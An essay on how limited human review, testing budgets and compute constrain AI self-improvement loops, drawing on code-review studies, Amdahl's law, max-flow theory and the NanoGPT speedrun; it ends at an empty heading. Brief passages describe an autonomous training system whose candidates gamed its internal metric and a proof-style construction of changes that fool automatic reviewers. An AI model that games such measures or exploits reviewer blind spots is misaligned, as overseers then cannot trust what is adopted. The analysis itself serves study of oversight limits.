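# How fixed human attention and compute limit the speed of AI self-improvement

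## How a fixed capacity flattens a self-improvement loop

A self-improvement loop, often called recursive self-improvement, is a process in which AI systems help produce better AI systems, which then help more. Parts of this loop already run inside AI companies, where models write code, propose and run experiments, and analyse the results, and people build what works into the next model. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats the loop as a property of the whole research operation, including its staff, computers and tests, rather than of a single program that rewrites itself.

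A self-improvement loop might speed itself up, with each better model producing more ideas for improvement and those ideas leading to the next model sooner. But the ideas have to be tested to find out whether they work, and testing takes chips, money and people's attention. If the supply of these stays fixed while the supply of ideas multiplies, AI systems can keep improving without the pace of improvement increasing.

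### From proposal to successor

In a self-improvement loop, a person or an AI agent proposes a candidate change, meaning one modification to code, training method or model. A test run shows whether the change works as intended. A human or automatic reviewer then examines the change and its results and accepts or rejects it. The team adopts the accepted changes and eventually builds them into a successor model, which helps propose the next ones.

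Every stage has a capacity limit, a ceiling on how many candidate changes it can handle per week. For testing, the ceiling comes from the evaluation budget: the test runs, money or compute available for finding out whether changes work. For review, it comes from the time people have to read and judge. In the simplest version of the arithmetic, the narrowest stage sets the flow:

adopted changes per week = acceptance rate × the smallest of (proposals, test capacity, review capacity)

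progress per week = adopted changes × per-change gain

Suppose a laboratory can test 150 changes a week, and its reviewers can judge 80 and accept a quarter of those they judge. Each accepted change improves the AI by an average of 0.5%, the per-change gain. With 60 proposals a week, neither limit matters. The reviewers accept 15 changes, which compound to a gain of about 7.8%. If AI agents raise the number of proposals to 1,000 a week, the reviewers still judge 80 and accept 20, for a weekly gain of about 10.5%. The other 920 proposals wait in a queue or are thrown away. Nearly seventeen times as many proposals lead to only a third more adopted changes, and 80 proposals would have produced the same gain.

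In a real loop, a better AI makes more proposals, and the weekly gain flattens once there are more than reviewers can judge. Suppose the number of proposals rises in proportion to the AI's level, from 60 a week at the start to 120 when the level has doubled. If testing and review had no limits, the weekly gain would climb from 7.8% to 8.4%, 9.1% and 10.0% over the first four weeks. It would reach 23% in the tenth week, and in the fourteenth the AI would more than double its level. If reviewers can judge only 80 changes a week, the first four weeks are the same, but the gain stays at 10.5% from the fifth week on. After fourteen weeks the AI is at about 3.8 times its starting level, compared with 19 times without the limits.

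Burtsev uses the term "operational closure" for the fraction of a better AI's potential contribution that makes it through the pipeline. This fraction can fall as the volume of work rises, because human review and experimental capacity become limiting. In the example, the pipeline handles every proposal at 60 a week but only 8% of them at 1,000 a week. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the same possibility more broadly, counting human labour, compute and data among the inputs whose shortage could weaken the loop.

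The formula holds the acceptance rate at a quarter however many proposals arrive, which is optimistic because a large number of machine-made proposals may well be worse, or more repetitive, than a small number of human ones. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that many agents with the same training tend to converge on the same ideas. It cites an experiment in which models received research questions from unpublished conference submissions, and the researchers who wrote those submissions graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but did not recognise when an approach had failed and they should start over. If the acceptance rate in the worked example fell from 25% to 15%, the 80 reviews would yield 12 adopted changes and a weekly gain of about 6.2%, which is less than the laboratory achieved with 60 proposals.

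### Two ways to get more through

One remedy is to screen changes more strictly before they reach reviewers. If better screening raises the acceptance rate to 50%, the same 80 reviews produce 40 adopted changes and a weekly gain of about 22%, without anyone having to read faster. Screening can raise the weekly gain to at most about 49%, the gain if reviewers accept all 80 changes.

Where the screening takes place also matters. Suppose a quarter of all proposals are good and the tests identify them perfectly. A random 150 of the 1,000 proposals will contain 37 or 38 good ones on average, slightly too few to give the reviewers 40 acceptances. To reach 50%, the laboratory needs some quick way to pick promising proposals before testing them. Researchers usually call this ability judgement or taste.

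There is some evidence that models are acquiring a sense of what to try next. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's essay about its use of its own Claude models, describes 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a direction that turned out to be a detour. Models saw the work up to that point and suggested a next step, and a separate model that knew how the session ended compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. But these moments were chosen because the researcher had room to do better. On 127 others, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. So a model might improve on a weak choice fairly often and still be a poor replacement for a good researcher's sense of what to try.

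The other remedy is to add an automatic reviewer that works alongside the human ones, can handle 200 changes a week, and can approve them by itself. This raises review capacity to 280 changes a week, so testing becomes the limit, at 150. With acceptance back at a quarter, the laboratory adopts between 37 and 38 changes a week and gains about 21%. Doubling the automatic reviewer's capacity or hiring more people to read code would not increase that gain.

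An automatic reviewer raises the 80-change limit only if it works alongside the human reviewers and can approve changes by itself. If every change must pass the automatic reviewer and then a human, the limit stands, and the automatic reviewer can only improve the screening.

The mathematics of networks makes this exact. In *Maximal Flow Through a Network* (1956), Ford and Fulkerson asked how much traffic a railway network can carry between two cities when each line has a maximum load. They proved that the maximum flow equals the smallest combined capacity of any set of lines that together block every route. A 1955 railway study, reproduced in the lecture notes *Maximum Flows and Minimum Cuts* (2005), had applied the idea to the lines from the western Soviet Union into Eastern Europe. It found a maximum flow of 163,000 tons and labeled the set of lines with exactly that combined capacity "The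 bottleneck".

In a self-improvement loop, a cut set is a set of stages such that every route from proposal to adoption passes through at least one of them. The combined capacity of those stages limits the flow of changes. Human review was a cut set by itself while every change had to go through it. Once changes can go through either human or automatic review, the two together form a cut set with a capacity of 280. Testing is still a cut set by itself because every route includes it. The stage that people complain about most may therefore not be the one worth expanding. If testing and review could each handle exactly 80 changes, expanding only one of them would not increase the flow.

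Real laboratories may do worse than their smallest cut set suggests. Ford and Fulkerson's theorem covers traffic that can take any route, but they also gave an example in which each source could send goods only to its own destination. The smallest cut had a capacity of 4, and the best achievable flow was 3. Something similar can happen if changes to training code and changes to safety filters need different specialists, because one group can have a backlog while the other has time to spare.

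Expanding testing capacity also takes a lot of compute. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a technical overview, notes that when an additional model has to judge every candidate, evaluation can take as much compute as generating the candidates, or more, in every cycle. The overview describes how best to divide a fixed budget between generating and judging candidates as an open problem.

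Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic reviewer can be perfect in general. Suppose a reviewer always reached a verdict, approved every change that improved the AI and rejected every change that did not. Somebody could then write a change that runs the reviewer on the change's own code, behaves badly if the verdict is "accept" and behaves well if it is "reject", so either verdict would be wrong. Letting the reviewer flip coins does not help if its error rate must stay below a fixed bound. The guarantees return if the laboratory limits how long each evaluation runs and considers a finite list of proposals, since a program can then check them all, but they apply only to the score that the limited evaluation measures. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the measured score and lowers the true one.

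These are worst-case results, so they don't show how often an ordinary reviewer errs on ordinary code, and human reviewers make mistakes too. But a milder version of the problem has already occurred in practice. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes A-Evolve-Training, an autonomous system that spent several weeks improving the later training stages of a language model with no human in the loop. Partway through, its candidates were setting records on the system's internal measure without scoring any better on the external one. The system detected this and changed its search; otherwise it would have kept adopting changes that did nothing useful.

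A weak automatic reviewer keeps the number of adopted changes high but lowers the average gain per change. Suppose the human reviewers still accept 20 good changes a week, while the automatic one accepts another 17 or 18 that add only 0.1% each. The weekly gain is then about 12%, compared with 21% if the automatic reviewer were as good as the humans and 10.5% without it. If its changes did harm on average, the laboratory would do better to switch it off.

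Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improving AI and found that the evaluator, whatever its form, was the recurring bottleneck. Nearly all of the systems in those papers use an automatic signal to judge individual changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. People are therefore not involved in the weekly flow of changes, but every release still has to go through them.

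### Levelling off is not saturation

A fixed cap on adopted changes limits how many improvements arrive each week, but not how large each one is. What happens to the AI over time depends on the size of those improvements. People who use the word "plateau" often confuse levelling off, in which performance keeps improving but the rate of improvement stops rising, with saturation, in which performance itself stops rising.

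An AI starts at a level of 100, and 20 changes are adopted every week. The table shows the level it reaches under three assumptions about the gains.

| What the adopted changes add | Start | Week 10 | Week 26 | Week 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of the current level each | 100 | 271 | 1,338 | about 17,900 |
| 0.5 points each | 100 | 200 | 360 | 620 |
| 10 points in the first week, then a tenth less each week | 100 | 165 | 194 | just under 200 |

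With constant proportional gains, the AI grows exponentially, doubling about every seven weeks, and the doubling time never shortens. The raw numbers still form a curve that rises steeply. This is one reason Burtsev warns against treating rapid progress as evidence that a loop is amplifying itself. A large, steady flow of improvements is enough to produce rapid progress.

The AI adds ten points every week, so its total grows in a straight line. Each gain is a smaller share of the total than the last, falling from 10% in the first week to less than 2% by the end of the year.

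Self-improvement can level off if each gain is smaller than the last. In *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of whether AI could rapidly exceed human intelligence, Chalmers (2010) considers a case in which a 10% increase in intelligence leads to only a 5% increase in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. If that pattern continued forever, the total increase would never exceed about 21%. Intelligence levels off only if the gains shrink fast enough. If they shrink in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, it rises without limit, though ever more slowly.

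One piece of evidence about which of these patterns fits AI comes from the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper in which the philosopher David Thorstad argues against an intelligence explosion. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 to 114 billion. Over such exponential growth in hardware, performance at chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction improved only linearly. This seems to count against constant proportional gains, but the evidence is limited because hardware is only one input, and doubling the number of transistors is not the same as adopting a change to a training method.

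The boundary between the first two rows of the table also depends partly on the choice of scale. The usual chess rating is a logarithmic measure of the odds of winning, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Chalmers notes more generally that an argument for explosive growth on one scale of intelligence will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it. Saturation does not depend on this choice, because a level that has stopped rising has stopped on any sensible scale.

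The gain per change may also grow. If better AI proposes better changes, so that each adopted one adds 1% instead of 0.5%, the same 20 changes produce a weekly gain of 22%. If the gain per change kept rising, the loop would accelerate even with the cap in place. The loop therefore flattens only if the number of adopted changes is fixed and their average gain does not grow. Bigger improvements may also take longer to test and read, so a laboratory cannot count on reviewing 80 of them in a week.

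### Amdahl's law

The pipeline formula is about how many changes get through per week. An older rule from computing concerns how long a single job takes when only part of it speeds up. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a change takes five days of work, four that AI can do and one that only a person can do, then f is 0.8. If AI does its part ten times as fast, the four days shrink to 0.4, the job takes 1.4 days, and the speed-up is about 3.6. Even if AI does its part instantly, the job still takes a day, so the speed-up can never exceed 5. When 95% of a job can be sped up, the limit is 20, which is the example in Saylor Academy's course material on the subject.

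The rule is named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, although the article it comes from contains no equations. Amdahl (1967) argued against the idea that large gains in computing could come only from connecting many processors. About 40% of the instructions in production computing went to what he called data management housekeeping, which seemed to have to run in sequence. With effort, engineers might halve that share, but they were very unlikely to cut it to a third. The housekeeping alone would limit overall speed to between five and seven times that of a single sequential processor, however fast everything else ran.

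AI companies now apply the same reasoning to themselves. In its essay, Anthropic cites Amdahl's law and reports seeing one sign of it, as human code review became a new bottleneck once staff began to produce more code. The company also has far more new ideas and projects than it can pursue.

The ceiling may not be permanent, for two reasons. First, Amdahl himself observed that engineers had kept overcoming obstacles even when it was hard to foresee how. Second, his law applies to a fixed job, and the job can change. When his article was reprinted in 2007, Justin Rattner of Intel noted that the sequential part can shrink to almost nothing on larger problems. A laboratory with very fast AI would presumably reorganise its research around what the AI does well, which would raise f.

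Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models a fixed research staff working with AI that can do a share f of research tasks. Even with unlimited compute for running the AI, research output cannot exceed (1/(1 − f))^(1/(1 − σ)) times what the staff could produce alone. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how well more work on one task makes up for less on another. If f is 0.8 and tasks cannot make up for each other at all (σ = 0), the ceiling is 5 times the staff's output, as in Amdahl's law. With Tadepalli's preferred σ of 0.61, it is about 62 times.

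Changing one parameter makes that enormous difference, which suggests some caution about any ceiling calculated from the share of tasks that people still do. The ceiling also rises as AI takes over more tasks. At f = 0.9, it is 10 on the strict assumption and more than 360 on the looser one. However, Tadepalli's model includes only the compute for running automated researchers and leaves out the compute that experiments need, so a laboratory could be far below its human ceiling and still be waiting for test runs.

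### The premise that a capacity limit denies

The idea of runaway AI progress goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He argued that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine than people could. Its successors could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

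In Chalmers's reconstruction, the argument relies on the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Most critics dispute this thesis, usually by claiming that returns diminish. A capacity limit can flatten the loop even if the thesis is true. The machines in the worked example may be extremely good at design, and their 1,000 proposals may all be excellent.

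Chalmers argues that a sequence of ever better machines follows "if every machine in turn does what it is capable of". This premise fails when a machine's proposals have to wait for a test run or a reviewer. Suppose each new generation requires 500 adopted changes and the pipeline adopts 20 a week. Every generation then takes at least 25 weeks, however fast its designers think. Chalmers also describes a scenario in which each machine is twice as fast as its predecessor and builds the next one in half the time, so that infinitely many generations fit into four years. That cannot happen here because the time between generations stops halving once it reaches 25 weeks.

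It is less clear whether a shortage of this sort refutes the argument or just interrupts it. Chalmers's conclusion holds only in the absence of what he calls defeaters, circumstances such as a war that prevent a system from using its abilities. He notes that resource limitations are hard to classify, since they can be counted as unfavourable circumstances or taken to show that the system never had the ability. If a shortage of reviewers is an unfavourable circumstance, then a laboratory that finds more reviewers has removed it, and Good's argument applies again. But designing a better machine arguably includes finding out that it is better, in which case a system that cannot get its designs tested lacks part of the ability that Good attributed to it.

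On either reading, the limit affects when superintelligence arrives more than whether it does. If the gains are proportional, as in the first row of the table, a loop with a fixed cap will eventually pass any given level.

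## Code review when AI writes most of the code

In software work, a shortage of human attention is easiest to see in code review, because companies keep records of reviews. A programmer who wants to change shared code opens a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can read, comment on and approve before the programmer merges it into the main code. The records show who wrote each pull request, who read it, what they wrote about it and how long each step took. AI laboratories rarely publish such records, so the most detailed evidence comes from an ordinary software company.

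### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of an unnamed mid-sized company that sells software to businesses told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because the company did not cap spending on AI tools, the paper treats the company's results as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

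The developers started using AI in different months. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that month, then subtracted the change over the same period among other developers whose use of AI had not changed. This removes the effect of anything that affected everyone at once, such as the order itself. The comparison is still weaker than an experiment because the developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools.

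The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and then kept growing with use. In the main estimate from He et al., AI use accounted for a factor of about 1.5 by the end, and a company-wide trend accounted for the rest. Two stricter methods gave an average adoption effect of only 14% to 18%, though they probably understate a gain that grows over time.

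The developers were producing more code. If they had gamed the public target by splitting changes into several, pull requests would have tended to shrink, but the median grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. None of these checks measures how much the code accomplished.

The number of pull requests at the company grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. Reviews in which a person wrote at least one comment, which He and colleagues call substantive, fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%. Approvals without a comment stayed at about half of pull requests.

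The amount of careful reviewing per person changed little. The share of pull requests that received a written comment fell from 39% to 21%, but total volume grew to 3.1 times its original level, so the number with a comment rose by about two-thirds, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. If the company had required written comments on 39% of pull requests, the same effort would have covered about 1.7 times the original volume instead of 3.1 times. It seems unlikely that reviewers read twice as much with the same care, though an approval without comment can follow a careful reading that found no problems.

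Review was also slower for AI-written code. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. Across the company, the time within which 90% of merged pull requests were finished rose to about 66 hours in 2025 and fell again in early 2026. For pull requests with a substantive human review, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The overall figure recovered because fewer pull requests received a substantive human review.

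So far there is little sign that this did obvious damage. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, stayed roughly constant, with a slight decline. People who submitted AI-written changes were more likely to open a bug fix in the following week, but they were also more likely to open a new feature, by almost the same margin. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they do not rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

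At three times the volume of changes, a constant share of reverts means nearly three times as many reverts, which matters to a company if every faulty change can cause an outage. The share matters more for a self-improvement loop that depends on the average gain per change. But a change is reverted only if somebody notices the fault, and people at this company were examining a smaller part of the code.

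### From lines of code to releases

Developers can merge more code without finishing more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-sharing platform. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared their output around 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. They studied three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that write code while the developer supervises; and agents that work on a task alone.

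Together, the three raised the number of commits, which are saved bundles of related changes, by about 180%. The number of projects a developer worked on rose by 50%, and releases, the packaged versions meant for users, by 30%. The gain shrinks along the way:

| Output per developer | With autocomplete | Added by supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
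| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Comparing 180% with 30% somewhat overstates the loss, because agents that work alone add to the first number but can't publish releases, so they don't add to the second. For supervised agents, the fair comparison is 109% more commits and 20% more releases, which is still a large gap.

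Much of that loss comes early, between lines of code and commits, and another large part comes after developers open their pull requests. This later stage includes human review, integration, testing and the decision to publish. Demirer and colleagues therefore show that the later stages reduce the gain, but not how much of the reduction is due to review.

To describe the pattern, they use a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with further effort, which they hold fixed. If the earlier output grows by a factor A, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

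[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ measures how strongly a stage depends on the output it receives, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between that output and the effort added to it. The autocomplete results fit best with θ at about 0.75 and σ at about 0.25, so ρ is −3. With these values, even an unlimited supply from one stage raises the next stage's output by at most 59%.

The limit gets much tighter over several stages. Applying the formula five times, from lines of code to releases, gives a ceiling of about 9.5% on the increase in releases, even with an infinite amount of code. The 228% increase in code from autocomplete already gives 9.1%. On this model, writing still more code would have barely increased releases, so the larger effect of agents must come from help with later stages. That agrees with the data, since supervised agents produced more commits and pull requests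 than the model predicts for a tool that only writes code. Demirer and colleagues describe the model as highly stylised, and I would not put much weight on the exact ceiling. The more reliable conclusion is that where a tool enters the process can matter more than how much code it writes.

Some of the apparent loss could come from how the stages are measured. AI tools often write wordier code, which inflates the count of lines and perhaps files, but this cannot explain why commits rose so much more than releases. Developers might also have started saving their work in smaller pieces, which would inflate the number of commits. However, lines rose more than eightfold while commits only doubled, so the average commit contained about four times as many lines. Finally, people might adopt a new tool just when they are about to be busy. Demirer and colleagues checked this with Docker, a popular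 programming tool without AI, and found a lasting rise in commits of only about 23%.

The possibility that releases are getting bigger is harder to dismiss. If a developer puts all the extra work into one existing project and keeps the same release schedule, the counts in the last two rows of the table don't rise, but users may still get more with each version. Counting releases would then understate how much work gets through the later stages.

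Weak demand might matter too, as developers have little reason to publish software that nobody wants. The number of new apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps and Chrome extensions did not rise with supply either. The new apps may be worse, or users may have no more time to find and try them. Demirer and colleagues cannot distinguish between these explanations, and about a year of data may be too short for good apps to find an audience.

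Weak demand is a less likely explanation inside an AI laboratory, because the laboratory uses its own improved training code and wants every improvement it can get. The effort of checking and combining changes remains a possible explanation.

### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Some of the code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude produced more than 800 fixes for a class of errors, a job the engineer in charge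 estimated would have taken a person four years.

Anthropic calls human review a bottleneck but has not published review times, comment rates or the load per reviewer. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how closely anyone reads the code, though they can see that far more of it passes review than before.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code means for research. His note estimates researcher uplift, the factor by which AI would have to speed up everything a researcher does to have the same effect. In the simplest version, research output depends on code and on all other work, such as thinking and discussion, and AI speeds up only the coding. If researchers spent a share β of their time on code before AI, and code output then rises by a factor M, the uplift is

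U = M^β

With β at one half and M at 8, this gives about 2.8.

That formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work, but the uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for elasticities from 0.5 to 2. If the two are strong complements, researchers would produce eight times as much code only if coding had become enormously faster, which would free a lot of time for other work. If they are close substitutes, a smaller speed-up is enough, because researchers move most of their time into coding.

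A strict bottleneck does not fit the eightfold figure. Suppose that each research result needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, and that coding and the other work each used to take half of a researcher's time. If writing code took no time, researchers could spend all their time on the other work and get twice as many results, which would need only twice as much code. Anyone producing eight times as much code must either be getting some value from the extra code or be wasting effort.

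Kwa considers the second possibility. If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI-written code is also 1.83 times as wordy, a rough figure from an earlier METR experiment, the uplift falls to between about 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also write code because it has become fun, or build tools of little use. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5. His colleague Nate Rush thinks a single measure can't support such a large conclusion. Rush suggests code might be 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it might have very little value, which leaves roughly 2.5 times as much real code. Kwa's simplest formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6.

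The GitHub results give some support to Rush's caution. Supervised agents there also raised the number of lines about eightfold, but releases rose by a fifth. The comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic counts lines that have passed review and GitHub developers often work on hobby projects. Still, it shows that code can increase eightfold with only a small rise in finished products. Kwa excludes this possibility by assuming that people use their time sensibly.

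A large researcher uplift would speed up the whole laboratory by a smaller factor, because research also needs compute. Kwa cites a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the speed of progress varies roughly as researcher speed to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. With unchanged compute, an uplift of 2.8 would then make progress about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 3.5. This may explain how Kwa's estimate is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that its speedup from AI was well short of a lasting doubling in its pace of progress.

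### When finding outruns fixing

Software security shows how a queue forms when AI speeds up only one stage of the work. For a project called Glasswing, Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects for security flaws. The maintainers, many of them volunteers, then had to check each report and write or approve a fix. The Next Web reported an early count of 1,726 confirmed flaws and 97 patches, or about 18 flaws for every patch.

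Anthropic keeps a public ledger of these findings. Five months into the effort, the security firm VulnCheck counted 202 fixed flaws in the ledger across 113 projects, an average of fewer than two per project.

Maintainers also have to check which reports are real. Anthropic puts the share of true findings at 91.4%, but VulnCheck doubts this because the ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five findings, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. If a maintainer can examine only five reports a week, these would take the whole week and lead to one security fix, and more reports of the same quality would lengthen the queue without increasing the number of fixes.

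### Automatic review and the standard of checking

The obvious response is to have AI review the code too. At Anthropic, an automatic Claude reviewer already reads every proposed change before it can merge. The company ran this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat service.

A third is a better result than it may sound, because these bugs had got past the company's engineers. The test therefore shows what an automatic reviewer adds to human review. Whether it could replace human review depends on how many bugs it would miss that people catch. The number of false alarms also matters, because somebody has to deal with them.

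Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested both kinds of bug. They collected 1,000 changes from open-source projects and 800 from a large company's private code, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. An AI agent reviewed each change without being told it contained a bug, and listed the problems it found in order of severity. It succeeded if the known bug was among the first five.

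On the open-source changes, the best agent found 71.9% of the bugs, up from a best score of 47.7% five months earlier. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging and 64.2% of those discovered only afterwards. The 64.2% figure is more comparable to Anthropic's test and is about twice the result there, though the bugs and models differ.

These numbers allow a rough comparison between human and automatic review. Suppose people catch 70 of every 100 bugs. The agent alone would find about 56 of those 70 and 19 of the remaining 30, or 75 in total, slightly more than the people. If careful reviewers catch 90 of every 100, the agent alone would find only about 78. The two perform equally well when people catch about 76. Using both would find more bugs than using either alone, with a total of about 89 in the first case and 96 in the second.

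So replacing human reviewers with an automatic one may raise or lower the standard of checking, depending on how good the human review was. At the company that doubled its output, a good AI agent might well have caught more bugs than a busy engineer who approved changes without comment. It might catch fewer than a careful reviewer who knows the code.

The calculation also favours the agent, because Yang and colleagues could include only bugs that people eventually found, and their score does not penalise false alarms. On private code, performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because finding those bugs more often required knowledge of the wider project. Agents also did worse on large changes that touched many kinds of file, and on bugs that depended on distant parts of the code. An AI laboratory's training code is private, large and full of connections between distant parts, so the open-source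 figures probably overstate how well agents would review it.

An AI reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code. Many of the changes in the test date from before AI coding agents, so it provides little evidence of how well a model reviews code by a similar model. Yang and colleagues found that agents sometimes believed misleading descriptions or comments in the code. If an AI writes a faulty change and a confident explanation of it, an AI reviewer could accept both.

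More compute can improve automatic review. Asking agents to explore the code more thoroughly improved detection by up to 5.8% and cost about 10% more. Using several agents together improved it by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much. One model's score rose from 36% to 57% with more reasoning, at 23 times the cost. A laboratory that relies on automatic review may therefore ease its shortage of reviewers but spend more on compute, which its experiments also need.

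Automatic comments do not necessarily save human time either. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers given AI-written reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and were no faster. In an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests, developers acted on many of the automatic comments, yet pull requests took longer to close. An automatic reviewer can raise the limit on review capacity only if it approves or rejects some changes without a person.

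The best candidates are small changes that affect one part of the code, have good tests and are easy to undo. If the agent handles these as well as people would, reviewers can spend more time on the difficult ones, and the company can merge more without lowering its standard. Changes to how a model is trained are poor candidates, because a bug may not crash anything and the only symptom might be a slightly worse model several weeks later. A revert count or a quick test would probably miss it.

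A company can find out which kind of automation it has by having people carefully review a random sample of the changes that its automatic reviewer approved. Suppose it merges 3,000 such changes a month and people review 100 of them. If they find serious bugs in two, probably a few dozen of the remaining changes have serious bugs too, though the sample is so small that the true number could easily be under ten or over 200. Reviewing 100 changes takes the same amount of human time whether the company merges 3,000 or 30,000. He and colleagues also advise companies to set targets for depth of review as well as output, and to track which code people no longer read.

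## Automated experiments under a fixed test budget

Reviewers can often judge a change to ordinary software by reading it, but a change to a language model's training method usually needs a trial, because even experts cannot tell from the code whether the model will learn faster. The number of trials a laboratory can run therefore limits how many improvements it can find.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, shows this process in unusual detail. Contestants compete to train a small language model with 124 million parameters in the shortest time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Training must bring the model's validation loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text outside its training data, down to 3.28. Contestants start from the previous record's code and publish their own, so the list of records is also a log of accepted changes.

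### Two years of records

In April, METR (2026) classified the first 77 records, which came from 36 contributors and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. In a July follow-up, METR (2026) counted 82 records and a cumulative 33-fold speed-up.

Trendshift's *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the contest's home page, lists the dates and training times of the first 23 records. Combined with METR's later figures, these show how often new records were set and how much each one reduced the training time.

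| Period | New records | Records per month | Average cut in training time per record | Cut per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to January 2025 | 19 | 4.8 | 12% | 45% |
| June 2025 to March 2026 | 55 | 5.5 | 1.3% | 7% |

Records came slightly more often in the later period, but each one gained only about a ninth as much, so a count of accepted changes would not show the steep slowdown.

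The monthly counts are only a rough guide to the pace of discovery. The four months between the two periods had only two records, both in late May. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* also directs readers to the open pull requests for updates because the repository's owner was inactive. Even a contest with an objective score can therefore be delayed while it waits for a person.

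The early records brought larger gains than the later ones because contestants were catching up with published research. Only one of the first 20 records introduced a new idea, the Muon optimizer, which is a method for adjusting a model's parameters. Developers have since used it to train several large models. About a third of the later records introduced new ideas. METR estimates that a 1% gain took about two hours of work when contestants used a known technique and roughly eight times as long when they had to invent one.

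Once contestants had used up most of the known techniques, the returns stopped falling. As training time fell from about 3 minutes to 1.5 minutes, each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, with no clear upward trend, which is close to the case of constant proportional gains. METR doubts that this stability would hold over a wider range.

The 16 hours are a rough estimate. Two leading contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together saved 9.8%. For the other records, METR used a Claude model to estimate the effort from the code and discussions, then raised those estimates by 58% because the model's estimates for the six known records had been too low. The total for all 82 records is about 1,650 hours. But one contributor reported spending about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, which the estimate excludes, so the true total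 could be quite a bit higher.

Contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One spent three days of a Christmas break on about 30 ideas, of which one worked and saved 3.1%. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students tried a couple of dozen changes to optimizers, schedules and model design. Nearly all failed, and the one that set a record saved about 0.6 seconds out of 81.8. The log of accepted changes therefore shows only a small part of the testing.

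### What agents achieved with $10,000

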